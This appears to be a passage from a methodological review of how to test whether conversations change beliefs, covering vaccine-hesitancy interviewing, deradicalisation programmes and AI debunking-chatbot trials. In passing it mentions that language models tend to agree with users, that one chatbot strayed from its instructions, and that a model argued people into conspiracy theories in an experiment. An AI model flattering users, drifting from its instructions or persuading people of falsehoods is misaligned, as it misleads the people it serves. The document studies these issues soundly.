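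The 5.8-point estimate may be too low, because midwives explained some of the leaflet's contents when they handed it over, which could have made the leaflet more effective than usual. It may also be too high, because a mother who has just spent half an hour with a friendly midwife may want to give the answers the midwife hopes for. The net effect was larger, at 9.9 points, among mothers who started with high hesitancy. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain this, since it would also have affected the leaflet group.

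The trial measured how sure mothers were that they would vaccinate at two months, not whether they did. Detecting an increase in vaccination would have taken a larger trial, because rates were already high in France, which requires 11 childhood vaccines for entry to daycare and school. The interview raised mothers' certainty by a net 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. However, the interview group had started lower, at 8.3 against 8.7, so it had more room to rise, and some of the gain may be regression to the mean.

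Ramalli, Cogordan and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained impact of motivational interviewing on reducing vaccine hesitancy among postpartum mothers*, contacted the mothers again about seven months later. In the raw figures, hesitancy was 8.4 points below its starting level in the interview group and 4.1 points below it in the leaflet group, a difference of 4.3 points. Their headline result is a larger difference of 10.1 points, which would mean the effect had nearly doubled since the maternity ward.

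The rest of the 10.1 comes from statistical adjustment. Only 407 of the 733 mothers answered the follow-up, about 60% of the interview group and 51% of the leaflet group by my calculation from the published percentages. Those who answered had been less hesitant at the start than those who didn't. Ramalli and colleagues used Heckman correction, which models who responds in order to estimate what the result would have been without this selective loss. The method is reasonable here, but it depends on assumptions about the missing mothers that cannot be fully tested with the data. The trial gives fairly good evidence that some of the effect lasted seven months, and much weaker evidence that it grew.

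### Larger reviews and the loss of effect over time

In *Addressing vaccine hesitancy* (2025), Labbé, Bacon and colleagues combined trials that measured vaccination itself. They expected motivational approaches to do better than educating people about vaccines. In 55 randomised trials, education made people 10% more likely to get vaccinated than usual care did. In the four randomised trials of motivational approaches, the estimate was 7% more likely, with a confidence interval from 22% less likely to 45% more likely. These trials are too few, and their results too varied, to show whether the method works.

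The review suggests that education has a small benefit on average, whereas supporters of motivational interviewing often claim that giving hesitant parents more facts is useless or even makes them more hesitant. Another review, *Interventions Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy*, similarly found that approaches based on information and on motivation generally did best, although it judged only 14 of its 59 studies to be at low risk of bias.

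There is far more evidence on alcohol and drugs. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023) covers 93 randomised trials with 22,776 participants. The table gives the review's average effects in standard deviations, the same unit as *d*. Positive numbers favour motivational interviewing.

| When researchers measured substance use | Against no treatment | Against usual treatment | Against assessment and feedback | Against another active treatment |
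|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after treatment | 0.48 | −0.14 | No data | 0.07 |
| Short-term follow-up | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Medium-term follow-up | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Long-term follow-up | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Compared with no treatment, the effect falls from 0.48 to 0.12 and is no longer statistically significant at the longest follow-up. However, different trials contributed to each figure, and the 0.48 comes from only six trials with 471 people, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.89. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from small early studies with unusually large effects. A decline is still the most natural reading, because the short-term figure of 0.20 comes from 19 trials and is much more precise.

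The last column shows that motivational interviewing had no detectable advantage at any point over other active treatments, such as an educational programme about drugs and alcohol. This suggests that much of its benefit comes from features that many treatments share, such as time with an attentive person. Motivational interviewing did slightly better than assessment and feedback, in which people received reading material and could ask questions but had no counselling. Cochrane has moderate confidence in that small benefit and low or very low confidence in the other figures in the table.

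A single conversation may work better for encouraging vaccination than for reducing drinking. A parent has to act on only a few dates in the baby's first months, and a vaccination cannot be undone, while someone who wants to drink less has to keep making that choice. Beliefs are probably somewhere in between. A person who gives up a conspiracy theory does not have to keep making that decision every day, but may still see the friends and websites that promoted it.

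### What this means for AI interviewers

Language models can ask open questions and reflect back what people say, so building an AI motivational interviewer is much easier than showing that it changes what people do. Developers can have a second language model play a hesitant parent, then ask experts to score the transcripts with a tool such as MITI. This can help catch an interviewer that lectures or invents facts before it talks to a real parent, but it can't show whether real parents would take their children to a clinic. A simulated parent may also be easier to persuade than a real one, since language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to.

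Expert ratings are similarly limited. They can show that a chatbot follows the method, but the human trials leave some doubt about how much the method itself adds. *A Theory and Evidence-Based Artificial Intelligence-Driven Motivational Digital Assistant* describes the development and validation of an assistant for vaccine hesitancy. Such work is a sensible step before a trial of the assistant that counts vaccinations, but it cannot replace that trial. The human trials cannot replace it either, because nearly all of them involved a trained person. Of the ten studies of motivational approaches in Labbé and colleagues' review, only one delivered the conversation online.

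The closest evidence from real people comes from the "street epistemologist" chatbot, which, like motivational interviewing, relied on questions. It did no better than a writing exercise. An AI interviewer could do better by drawing out change talk and offering information, but its developers would need to show that it beats the writing exercise, which costs almost nothing.

Fidelity should be easier to check for AI than for midwives, because the operator has a written record of every conversation. Researchers could code a random sample of conversations from the trial and another from public use, and repeat the check whenever the model changes. A prompt that asks for motivational interviewing is not enough evidence that users received it, because a chatbot can stray from its instructions, as one did in the Maryland thesis on election fraud.

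The French trial, like the HPV chatbot trial, shows why an AI interviewer should have to do better than a good leaflet. If its developers also claim that the interviewing style causes the improvement, they also need to compare it with a chatbot that spends as long answering parents' questions without that style.

A trial can use a vaccination register to measure behaviour without losing half its participants. Quebec's register let researchers see whether a child had been vaccinated even if the parents stopped answering questionnaires, and the person who extracted the PromoVac records did not know which group each child was in. With users' permission, a trial of a vaccine chatbot could do the same and check the register again after seven months and two years. Developers of chatbots that target conspiracy theories have no such register, so they will have to rely more on questionnaires and on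 keeping participants in the study for months.

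## Why is it so hard to tell whether deradicalisation programmes work?

Vaccine researchers can check an immunisation register to see whether a conversation changed what parents did. Researchers who study violent extremists could similarly use arrest records, but few people convicted of terrorism commit another terrorist offence, whether or not they have been through a programme. Evaluators often have to rely on what participants say about their own views, and a prisoner who hopes for release has a strong reason to say what staff want to hear.

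### What the programmes do

Many programmes use case management, in which staff assess each person, plan help to suit that person and follow the case until it closes. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) describes a wide range of help, including mentoring, job training, religious or ideological guidance, work with families, mental health care and help with housing.

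*Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?* (Maiberg, 2026) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners in Europe and North America who work mainly with far-right extremists and violent Islamists. Much of what they do is what friends or family would normally do. They go bowling with clients, help them move house, take them to the employment office and sometimes talk on the phone for an hour or two. They also discuss religion and ideology, but one former Islamic State member, a woman awaiting trial, just wanted to talk to people who already knew what the group was like.

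Programmes in some Muslim-majority countries have emphasised religious argument more than Western programmes have. In Malaysia, for example, staff held discussions about Islam's rejection of wanton violence. Such sessions are the closest human equivalent of a debunking dialogue. Western programmes tend to be more cautious, partly out of concern about how far a state should interfere with freedom of thought and religion.

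A 2025 review, *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs*, found 34 programmes for extremists, at least 24 of them for people in custody. Only five of the custody programmes clearly offered support after release, when participants first have a real chance to return to violence.

### Giving up the beliefs or giving up the violence

A programme can aim at deradicalisation, which means giving up extremist beliefs, or at disengagement, which means giving up extremist activity. A man might leave a violent group because he has fallen out with its leader, but still think its cause is right. *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?* (Horgan and Braddock, 2010) describes how, in Colombia, commanders sometimes disbanded a whole armed group, so even fighters who still supported its aims had to return to ordinary life.

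Researchers disagree about whether a successful programme must change people's beliefs or only stop their violence. Maiberg argues that it must do both, because the threat of violence remains for as long as the ideology does. Horgan and Braddock cite research suggesting that many people who leave terrorism have not changed their beliefs, and do not necessarily have to for their risk of going back to be low. To settle this, researchers would need to spend many years following people who left terrorism but kept their beliefs, and compare them with people who gave up both.

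Without an agreed definition of success, almost any outcome can count as one. Two of Maiberg's interviewees thought it a success if a client came to the programme and stayed. Another did not regard a client's departure for Syria as a failure, because the parents had asked for help too late. Earlier research that Maiberg cites found that only about half of practitioners used standardised tools or other set criteria to measure their impact. A terrorism scholar told her in 2018 that people who claim success "either lie or simply do not know what they are talking about". That is too harsh, because these people may well be helping their clients, but few of them could produce evidence that they are.

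### What the systematic reviews found

Tertiary prevention is work with people who are already radicalised. For *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs*, a Canadian-funded team searched the literature up to 2019 and found 11,836 records, only 17 of which contained a sufficiently robust evaluation of a programme. In those 17, attempts to change beliefs were harder to carry out and less effective on average than attempts to help people leave a group and rejoin society. Education, job training and social activities did well more often than religious teaching or online efforts to challenge extremist ideology. The team then screened studies from 2020 to 2024 and reached largely the same conclusions.

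This is discouraging for anyone who wants to argue people out of extremism, but the evidence is weak, and the reviewers warn that the studies had substantial methodological flaws. The two kinds of programme also have different goals, and it is easier to show that someone has found a job than that they have changed their mind. Some of the apparent gap in effectiveness may therefore reflect how hard each outcome is to demonstrate.

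Lewis and colleagues applied a stricter standard in their review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social programmes much as Cochrane does for medicine. To judge effectiveness, they accepted only experiments and the stronger quasi-experiments, which compare groups that researchers did not form at random. They found 47 eligible studies of case management, but all of them examined how staff delivered the programmes, and none met the standard for showing whether the programmes worked.

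A second Campbell review, *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025), covered children and adolescents. Of its 29 studies, one was an eligible evaluation of effectiveness. In that study, from a city in East Africa, all the young people attended a group programme and some also received individual support at home. The odds of joining a violent extremist group were 82% lower among those with the extra support (confidence interval 10% to 96% lower). Lewis and colleagues judged the study to be at serious risk of bias, so even this large difference is weak evidence that the support worked. The study's design is still useful because everybody received some help. Evaluators often object that leaving a control group of extremists without a programme would be unethical or dangerous, and comparing a basic version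 with a fuller one partly avoids that problem.

Good evaluations have been scarce for years. Gielen (2017), in *Countering Violent Extremism*, found 73 relevant studies, of which 14 tried to measure effects on the people a programme was meant for. None was a randomised trial. Gielen thinks researchers should worry less about ranking evaluations by design and more about what works, for whom and in what circumstances. XCEPT (2022), a research programme on conflict, likewise says the best evidence in this field would come from extensive interviews with staff and participants and more than five years of follow-up.

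This approach makes sense when mentors do something different for each client. Interviews can show why one man stayed away from his old friends and another went back. But they cannot show how many would have stayed away without the programme, which a government needs to know before it pays for one.

In 2025 Valdebenito and Eisner published a plan for a Campbell review that would combine study results statistically. They intend to count a fall in either extremist belief or extremist behaviour as success, so readers will need to see the results for each separately.

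### The Sri Lankan evaluation

One of the stronger quantitative studies comes from Sri Lanka, where the Tamil Tigers fought for a separate state from 1983 until the army defeated them in 2009. The government then held thousands of suspected members in what it called rehabilitation centres. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2017) examines what happened to their views. The full programme included academic and vocational classes, counselling, and mentoring by successful Tamils such as businesspeople, athletes and film stars. The researchers theorised that people join violent groups partly to feel that their lives matter, and that a programme has to offer them another way to feel this.

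According to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*, the first part of the study compared 490 people in the full programme with 111 who had access to only a minimal version. Both groups answered five questions about their support for violent extremism at the beginning and end of a year. Support fell more among those in the full programme.

This study is better than most because it has a comparison group. People in both groups had seen the Tigers lose the war and had spent a year in detention, so those experiences alone do not easily explain why one group changed more. But the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. If staff gave the full programme to the more cooperative detainees, or to those they expected to release sooner, that group might have changed more even without it.

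The answers are also open to doubt. Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, a critique on a Tamil advocacy site, points out that staff from the centres were present when detainees completed the survey. It also cites public sources linking two of the researchers to the programme, one as an adviser and the other as its leader, although the paper described those who carried out the research as unaffiliated with the government. The site is not neutral, but others can check these factual claims.

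The detainees were under severe pressure, and expressing support for the Tigers would have been risky. Global Issues' *SRI LANKA* (2010) reports that Human Rights Watch accused the government of holding more than 11,000 people arbitrarily and indefinitely, which the official in charge denied. The Ilankai Tamil Sangam critique describes unclear criteria for release, no access to lawyers and, citing UN investigators, torture and sexual violence at several centres.

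A control group removes the effect of such pressure only if both groups feel it equally and respond to it alike. People in the full programme spent more time with staff and mentors who talked about succeeding without terrorism, so they had more chances to learn which answers were acceptable. Their larger fall in measured extremism could reflect real change, better knowledge of the acceptable answers, or both.

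Some of the detainees may never have been extremists. The same critique cites a government count in which only 1,351 of roughly 12,000 detainees had been leaders or heavily involved in operations. Others had been forced to join or had spent only a few days with the Tigers. Low extremism among them at the end of the year would be weak evidence that the programme had worked.

In the second part of the study, 179 people who had completed the programme and gone home expressed less extreme views than 144 similar Tamils who had never joined the Tigers. The former detainees were no longer in custody, which answers one objection. But many still had to report to the authorities and received unannounced home visits, so they had more reason than the comparison group to be careful about what they told a researcher. Nobody had measured either group's views before the war ended, so the comparison also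 cannot show how much anyone's views had changed.

XCEPT considers the evidence for Sri Lanka's success good, but doubts that the programme would work as well elsewhere, because the Tigers had just been totally defeated and released members had no organisation to return to. Webber and colleagues found that people who kept in touch with other former fighters expressed more extreme views. The researchers thought these people might be at greater risk if the call for a separate state revived.

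### Selection and missing comparisons

The practitioners in Maiberg's study work with people who come to them voluntarily. Someone who contacts an exit programme may already have decided to leave the movement, so a good outcome could result more from that decision than from the mentor's work. A similar problem arises if programme staff choose the participants who seem most likely to change.

Re-arrest rates can be low without any attempt at deradicalisation, as they were in Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 allowed the early release of prisoners from groups that kept to the ceasefire. Horgan and Braddock report that of 450 people released, 16 were later re-arrested for terrorism-related activity, or fewer than 4%. The governments offered some help with money and work, but the scheme was part of a peace settlement and was not meant to change anyone's beliefs. If those 450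 people had also taken a deradicalisation course, its organisers could have claimed a 96% success rate.

A notorious failure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. A paper from the Hoover Institution describes Said Ali al-Shihri, who completed Saudi Arabia's programme and then became deputy leader of al-Qaeda in Yemen. The Saudi government said eleven graduates had returned to terrorism. Judging the programme from that figure requires knowing how many people completed it, how long the government tracked them afterwards, and how many similar people returned to terrorism without going through it.

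Practitioners know that clients may pretend to have changed. One told Maiberg that it is very hard for a client to trick staff who know them well. That may be true, but staff would not know if they had been fooled. Maiberg concludes that practitioners need help to check whether clients are lying. A prisoner who pretends to have changed might gain an earlier release, whereas participants in the trials of AI dialogues had little to gain from exaggerating their change of mind except a researcher's approval.

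### How rare outcomes affect the size of a trial

Behaviour is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but there may be very few further offences to count. Champion cites a database of 629 people convicted of terrorism in the United States between 2001 and 2020. It recorded 20 further offences, only 11 of them after release from prison, and none was an act of terrorism. By comparison, 30% to 60% of ordinary offenders may reoffend within three to five years.

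Suppose that 5% of people reoffend without a programme and 3% do with it. In a trial with 100 people in each group, researchers would expect five reoffenders in one group and three in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two reoffending rates. The number 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance (the trial's power) of finding a real one. With rates of 5% and 3%, the part in square brackets is 0.0766 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so each group needs about 1,500 people. A programme with 100 clients a year would need 30 years to recruit both groups.

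The table applies the same formula to other starting rates. In every row, the programme prevents 40% of the offences.

| Rate without the programme | Rate with the programme | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | 130 |
| 5% | 3% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 7,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 78,000 |

The first row roughly describes a trial with ordinary offenders, which is quite feasible. A terrorism trial would need an unmanageable number of participants because reoffending is so rare. Small programmes will also often see no reoffending at all. The Aldous chatbot, for example, was available to 52 former terrorists. If the true reoffending rate were 3%, there would be about a one in five chance that none of them reoffended, even if the programme did nothing.

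Evaluators can measure a more common outcome, such as continued contact with the group, or combine results from several countries. Using a more common outcome may reduce the number of participants needed to a few hundred, but researchers have to show that it predicts violence. Combining results requires programmes to agree on what they are measuring, and Maiberg's interviews suggest they are far from agreeing.

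### AI systems for extremists

No one appears to have published a randomised trial of AI dialogue with people who hold violent extremist views. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) describes the potential benefits of chatbots in this field as largely untested. The trials on antisemitic conspiracy theories come closest in subject, but their participants were members of the public who take surveys.

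One other trial, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, included direct questions about violence. The DebunkBot researchers recruited 1,042 Americans who held conspiratorial views about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Six to eight days after his death, a debunking dialogue lowered belief by 7.5 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by 6.5 points more than a list of the known facts. It had no detectable effect on support for political violence, which averaged 12.1 after the debunking dialogue, 12.0 after the unrelated chat and 9.9 after the list of facts.

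Support that low had little room to fall, so the result does not show that the dialogue would fail with people who do favour violence. Still, a chatbot can change what someone believes about an event without measurably changing their attitude to violence. A developer therefore cannot rely on trials that measured belief in conspiracy theories to claim an effect on violence.

The evidence on Aldous has the same weaknesses as the evidence on human programmes, and one more. As Champion describes it, the chatbot also produces the risk assessments that practitioners use. If the reported fall in risk came from those assessments, the chatbot was used both to deliver the treatment and to measure its effect. A user who learned to sound calmer and more hopeful in the chat could get a better score without becoming less dangerous. Users had a reason to try this because administrators could read the chats.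 An independent evaluator would need to measure risk in some other way, preferably without knowing who had used the chatbot.

Monitoring may do harm as well as distort the answers. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Primary and Secondary Prevention Programs*, which covers programmes for the general public and for people at risk, found 33 usable studies. The negative effects came mostly from programmes that focused on surveillance or targeted particular ethnic or religious groups. Many of the studies did not check for negative effects. A chatbot that reports to the authorities could do similar harm, and people might stop talking to it once they knew.

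Anonymous use would remove much of the reason to pretend, since nobody could reward a user for sounding moderate. But it would also prevent researchers from checking users' later behaviour against arrest records, unless users agreed to let an independent body link their answers to those records. People in custody may not be able to agree to that freely.

Software makes trials easier in some ways, because a developer can assign users at random, give everyone in a group the same version and recruit far more people than a team of mentors could. This would help most with the sample sizes in the table. However, very few of the people whose messages raised concern on a platform would ever commit an attack. If one in a thousand did, a trial would need about 78,000 people in each group to detect a 40% reduction and would have to follow them all for years, which would be difficult even for a large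 platform. Tests of general assistants, such as the benchmark that Jankowicz (2026) describes in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, assess whether chatbots encourage radicalisation, not whether they can reverse it.

The human evidence also suggests that an AI system may be best at arguing about ideology, which is the less useful part of the job. A chatbot can do this at any hour, but it cannot help a client move house or introduce him to new friends. The practitioners who took part in Blasiak's workshops and interviews agreed that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them. ThroughLine's planned tool would combine a chatbot with human support, according to Kaye. In France, the organisation CAPRI already uses a chatbot that gives advice about radicalisation and refers people to specialised services. It has about 50 users a month, of whom around 20% really need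 help, according to figures CAPRI gave Champion.

It would be much easier to test whether a chatbot can refer people to a human mentoring service than whether it can deradicalise them. A platform could randomly give some users a conversation with the chatbot and others only a link to the service, then count how many in each group contacted the service and were still in touch three months later. Those outcomes are common enough for a trial of realistic size, and the service could record them without asking anyone what they believed. A good result would justify using the chatbot for referral, but not claiming that it deradicalises people or that fewer of them go on to commit violence.

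## What trial design would show that the AI caused the change?

Suppose a developer reports that belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12 points among people who talked to its chatbot. The chatbot's arguments may have caused the fall, but the ratings might have drifted down anyway, some people might have given the answer they thought the developer wanted, or the most stubborn might have dropped out before the second rating. The developer has to design the trial so that the result would be visibly different if one of these other explanations were true.

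### Time, attention and the wish to please

Any control arm accounts for regression to the mean, provided both groups pass the same screening. Researchers can also collect two ratings before the conversation, using the first to decide who takes part and the second as the baseline. Most of the regression will have happened by the second rating.

A control group that has no contact with anyone is enough to show that the AI caused the change, but not whether any conversation would have had the same effect. Ten minutes with an attentive listener may make a person less suspicious, whatever the subject. Costello and colleagues therefore gave their control group a chat on an unrelated topic and told the model to draw out people's views and experiences. They sensibly used three topics so that the result would not depend on any one of them. For example, someone who has just complained to an AI about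 American hospitals might trust official accounts of a vaccine a little less.

Participants' wish to please is harder to rule out. In these experiments, the second rating question began "Now that you've had a chance to converse with the AI" and then repeated the participant's original statement. Someone who has just read three messages arguing against that statement can guess which way a helpful participant would move the slider, unlike someone who has just discussed cats and dogs. *Dialogues on Democracy* and the trial on antisemitic theories partly checked for this with a plain statement that the belief was wrong.

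Another approach is to have the AI argue in both directions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for it or against it. On average, belief moved substantially in the direction the model argued. If participants had only wanted to look sensible to university researchers, they would not have reported stronger belief in a conspiracy theory. They might still have gone along with whatever the AI argued, so the design rules out only the wish to look sensible, not the wish to agree with the AI. It also requires deliberately misleading people, so it is unsuitable for routine testing.

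### What each control arm allows a developer to claim

The right control arm depends on what the developer wants to say afterwards.

| Control arm | What it accounts for | What the developer can claim if the chatbot does better |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Regression to the mean and outside events | The chatbot is better than nothing |
| Unrelated chat | The same, plus the time and attention of a conversation | Something in the discussion of the belief made the difference |
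| Plain statement that the belief is wrong | Some of the pressure to give the expected answer | The arguments add something to the bare verdict |
| Standard leaflet | The information people can already get | The chatbot improves on existing materials |
| Trained human | The benefits of a skilled conversation | The chatbot does better than a person doing the same job |

The trials of debunking dialogues have mostly used the second and third of these arms, and none has used a trained human. Boissin and colleagues compared AI and expert labels, but GPT-4o wrote the messages under both. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might be similarly effective if they could supply comparable evidence. To test this, researchers would have to give human debunkers as much time as the chatbot and a way to look things up, and record the conversations to check what the debunkers did.

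A developer may only want to show that the chatbot is about as good as a human, since it would be cheaper and available at any hour. To do that, the developer has to set a limit in advance on how much worse the chatbot can acceptably be, and then show that the true gap is probably smaller. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial will often miss a real one. Costello and colleagues tested their variants of the dialogue against such a limit, set at a loss of half the effect. They describe it as lenient and say they chose it after seeing the data. A health service would probably want a stricter limit.

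Comparisons with a good alternative also need many more people. For ratings on a scale, and with the same 5% and 80% conventions as in the formula for reoffending, the number needed in each group is:

*n* = 15.7 × (*s* ÷ *D*)²

Here *D* is the difference the trial should detect and *s* is the standard deviation of people's final ratings after adjusting for their starting belief. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, *s* was roughly 22 points. With that value, a trial needs about 45 people in each group to detect a 13-point advantage over an unrelated chat, but about 840 in each group to detect a 3-point advantage over a leaflet. Developers therefore have a practical reason to choose the unrelated chat, which is the weaker comparison, even if they don't want to flatter their product.

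### A chatbot against public health text

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025, with Guntuku as senior author) tested a chatbot against both a weak and a strong control. The trial randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada to four groups. All had children who had not had the vaccine, or were unsure whether they had. The weak control group received no message. The strong control group spent at least three minutes reading about 600 to 700 words of their own government's material on the vaccine. The other two groups spent at least three minutes talking to GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The chatbot replied in its usual style to one group and used no more than three sentences at a time with the other.

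About a week earlier, the parents had first rated how likely they were to vaccinate, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap made it harder for them to remember their first answer and adjust the second to suit the researchers. Compared with no message, the government text raised the rating by 0.53 standard deviations, the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the brief chatbot by 0.33. The confidence intervals overlap, so the text's small lead over the usual chatbot could easily be chance. If the trial had compared the chatbots only with no message, both would have looked successful.

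After 45 days, only the government text still had a detectable effect, which had shrunk to 0.17. Sehgal and colleagues advise caution about this result because they recruited fewer parents than planned. Oddly, at 15 days the brief chatbot had an effect but the usual one, which had done better at first, did not. No group reported more vaccinations than the group with no message, although 45 days may be too short for parents to arrange an appointment. As in the French trial with midwives, a leaflet provided much of the apparent benefit of a conversation.

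Other researchers got a better result for a chatbot in an American trial that Sehgal and colleagues describe. A GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions more than a government brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot and gave both ratings in one session. Requiring the same minimum time for both formats, as Sehgal and colleagues did, is a fairer test of which persuades better per minute. However, it may be unfair to the chatbot if people would willingly spend longer with it, since a health service would benefit from that extra time. Researchers would have to study unpaid users to find out how long ordinary parents would stay, because paid participants can't show this.

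### Who gets into the analysis

The first experiment in *Just the Facts* began with 3,988 recruits, and Costello and colleagues analysed 1,290 of them. They removed the rest in this order:

| Reason for removal | People removed | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Failed a test meant to block automated accounts | 8 | 3,980 |
| Used a mobile device | 20 | 3,960 |
| Failed or did not reach an attention check | 297 | 3,663 |
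| Did not reach the AI conversation | 163 | 3,500 |
| Took part in a pilot of other models | 173 | 3,327 |
| Described no conspiracy belief | 1,828 | 1,499 |
| Rated their belief below 50 | 96 | 1,403 |
| Gave no rating after the conversation | 38 | 1,365 |
| Had an earlier record from the other recruitment wave | 75 | 1,290 |

The trial lost two-thirds of its recruits, but 1,924 of the 2,698 people removed had no belief for the chatbot to challenge. The number removed matters less than whether the treatment could have affected who remained. Only the 38 people without a final rating left after the conversation had begun. The AI could not have caused the earlier removals, though they do limit whom the result applies to.

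Costello and colleagues assigned people to versions of the dialogue before those people had described their theories. In two versions, the researchers changed the statement people rated or the point at which they rated it, so the same person might have passed the 50-point threshold in one version and failed it in another. The automatic screening also failed in those two versions for about the first 20 hours, and the researchers had to exclude 47 people whose answers were never classified. The second experiment avoided this problem by having people rate their belief before random assignment, and all trials should do the same where they can.

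Screening participants after the treatment is much riskier. If a chatbot has no effect but researchers remove everyone in its group who found the conversation unconvincing, the remaining people will seem to have changed their minds more than the control group. Ballot and colleagues removed participants who doubted that their partner was human, which could have caused a milder version of this bias.

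A good report should also say how the result changes when different participants are excluded. In the first experiment, the final sample included 75 people on their second attempt, after the researchers had excluded their first. Most of them had already talked to an AI in another part of the study. Leaving these people out changed none of the comparisons by more than 0.8 points. The number of participants can also change slightly as researchers revise a paper. An earlier version of this one reported 1,297 for the first experiment.

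### Who leaves before the end

In the second experiment, 18 of 354 people left the debunking dialogue without giving a final rating (5.1%). So did 3 of 367 people who read a single message (0.8%) and 5 of 208 who had an unrelated chat (2.4%). Some may have left because the AI annoyed them, but eight of the 26 left after a failed connection kept them from receiving any message from the AI. When Costello and colleagues excluded these eight, the debunking dialogue still had the highest dropout rate.

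Counting the dropouts as unchanged reduces the gap between the groups from 13.2 points to 12.5. The 336 people who finished the dialogue lowered their rating by 14.6 points on average, and adding the 18 dropouts with a change of zero reduces that average to 13.9. The same adjustment leaves the control group's average fall at about 1.4. The team's own reanalysis also gave a gap of 12.5 points.

A tougher check is to assume the worst about everyone who left. Suppose all 18 dropouts from the debunking dialogue had gone from 80 to 100, while all five from the unrelated chat had gone from 80 to 0. Even under these implausible assumptions, the effect would be about 9.5 points, so dropout can't explain the result of this experiment.

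The same check is far less reassuring when many people drop out. Suppose 45% of participants leave a trial, about as many as in Boissin and colleagues' study, and belief falls by 10 points among those who stay. Counting the dropouts as unchanged cuts the average fall to 5.5 points. If the dropouts' belief had instead risen by 12 points on average, there would be almost no overall fall.

In the HPV trial, about 19% of parents in each chatbot group gave no rating after the intervention, compared with 13% of those who read the government text and 10% of those who received no message. Sehgal and colleagues had planned to exclude people who failed attention checks or finished too quickly. Instead, they analysed all 1,297 parents in their assigned groups, an approach called intention to treat, and used the parents' other answers to estimate the missing ratings. This change made it harder to get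 a flattering result by excluding people, although departing from a preregistered plan is usually a warning sign. The estimates still depend on the missing parents being similar to parents who gave similar answers and stayed. The parents who left were slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start, so the chatbots' true effect could be a little smaller than estimated.

### The errors in the DebunkBot data

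Screening went wrong in the DebunkBot study, the best-known in the field. *Science* published the paper in September 2024, and in February 2026 it won the top annual prize of the journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A few months later, *Science* attached an expression of concern, a notice warning readers that the journal is looking into a problem with a paper.

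Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had learned that some of the published figures were hard to reproduce from the public data. When they investigated, they found that the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset, which can look like participants who never existed. The team gave *Science* a corrected analysis that started from the raw data, and reported that the results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. According to Retraction Watch, they had told the journal about the problem a month before the notice appeared.

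Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), published on 13 June, called the episode a false alarm, which is fair for the main finding. But for well over a year, anyone checking the paper's exact figures against the public data would have had difficulty, and the prize committee evidently missed the problem.

On 29 September 2026, Costello and colleagues released a corrected archive. The original abstract referred to 2,190 conspiracy believers, while the new one refers to 2,044 with ratings both before and after the conversation. The archive records how each response passed or failed the screening, and which attempt the team kept when someone took part more than once. A separate package contains the code, a detailed list of corrections and replacement supplementary materials. *Science* did not appear to have published a correction by early December 2026, so its evaluation may not be finished.

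Nyhan told Retraction Watch that journals should reproduce results from the authors' data and code before accepting a paper. That would help, but running the same code on the same data can repeat the original mistake. Someone would have had to apply the paper's screening rules independently to catch the faulty screening, and go back to the raw survey files to catch the spliced rows.

In *A Comment on Arechar et al.'s (2023) "Understanding and Combatting Misinformation"*, Le Foll, Leung and colleagues (2025) reran the original code of a study on Covid-19 misinformation, then rebuilt the analysis in a different programming language. An operator planning to release a belief-change system should commission a similarly thorough check of its main trial, starting from the raw data. This would cost far less than another trial.

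Other experts can also check a result by analysing the data in their own way. The New York Times (2026) describes a project called SCORE, which gave the data behind each of 100 papers to at least five teams. All the teams got roughly the same result as the original study in only about 57% of cases. Some of the disagreement came from reasonable choices about methods, so the other papers were not necessarily wrong, but a single analysis can make a result look more certain than it is. None of these checks can make up for a poor control arm, since the same flawed comparison will give the same answer each time.

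### What to fix and disclose about the AI

A developer testing a chatbot has more to specify than a drug company, which can define the treatment in a trial by its compound and dose. This is partly because the language model may do several jobs. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, GPT-4 judged whether people had described a conspiracy theory, wrote the statement they rated and then argued against it. Changing the model or its instructions could therefore change who takes part and what the trial measures, as well as how persuasive the chatbot is.

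Costello and colleagues removed 55% of the people who reached screening in their first experiment, and 20% in their second, because the model found no conspiracy belief in their answers. The second experiment's prompt told the model to accept borderline cases, such as sightings of legendary creatures, and to include people when in doubt. The team had also changed the question it asked participants and recruited more Republicans, so the prompt may explain only part of the difference.

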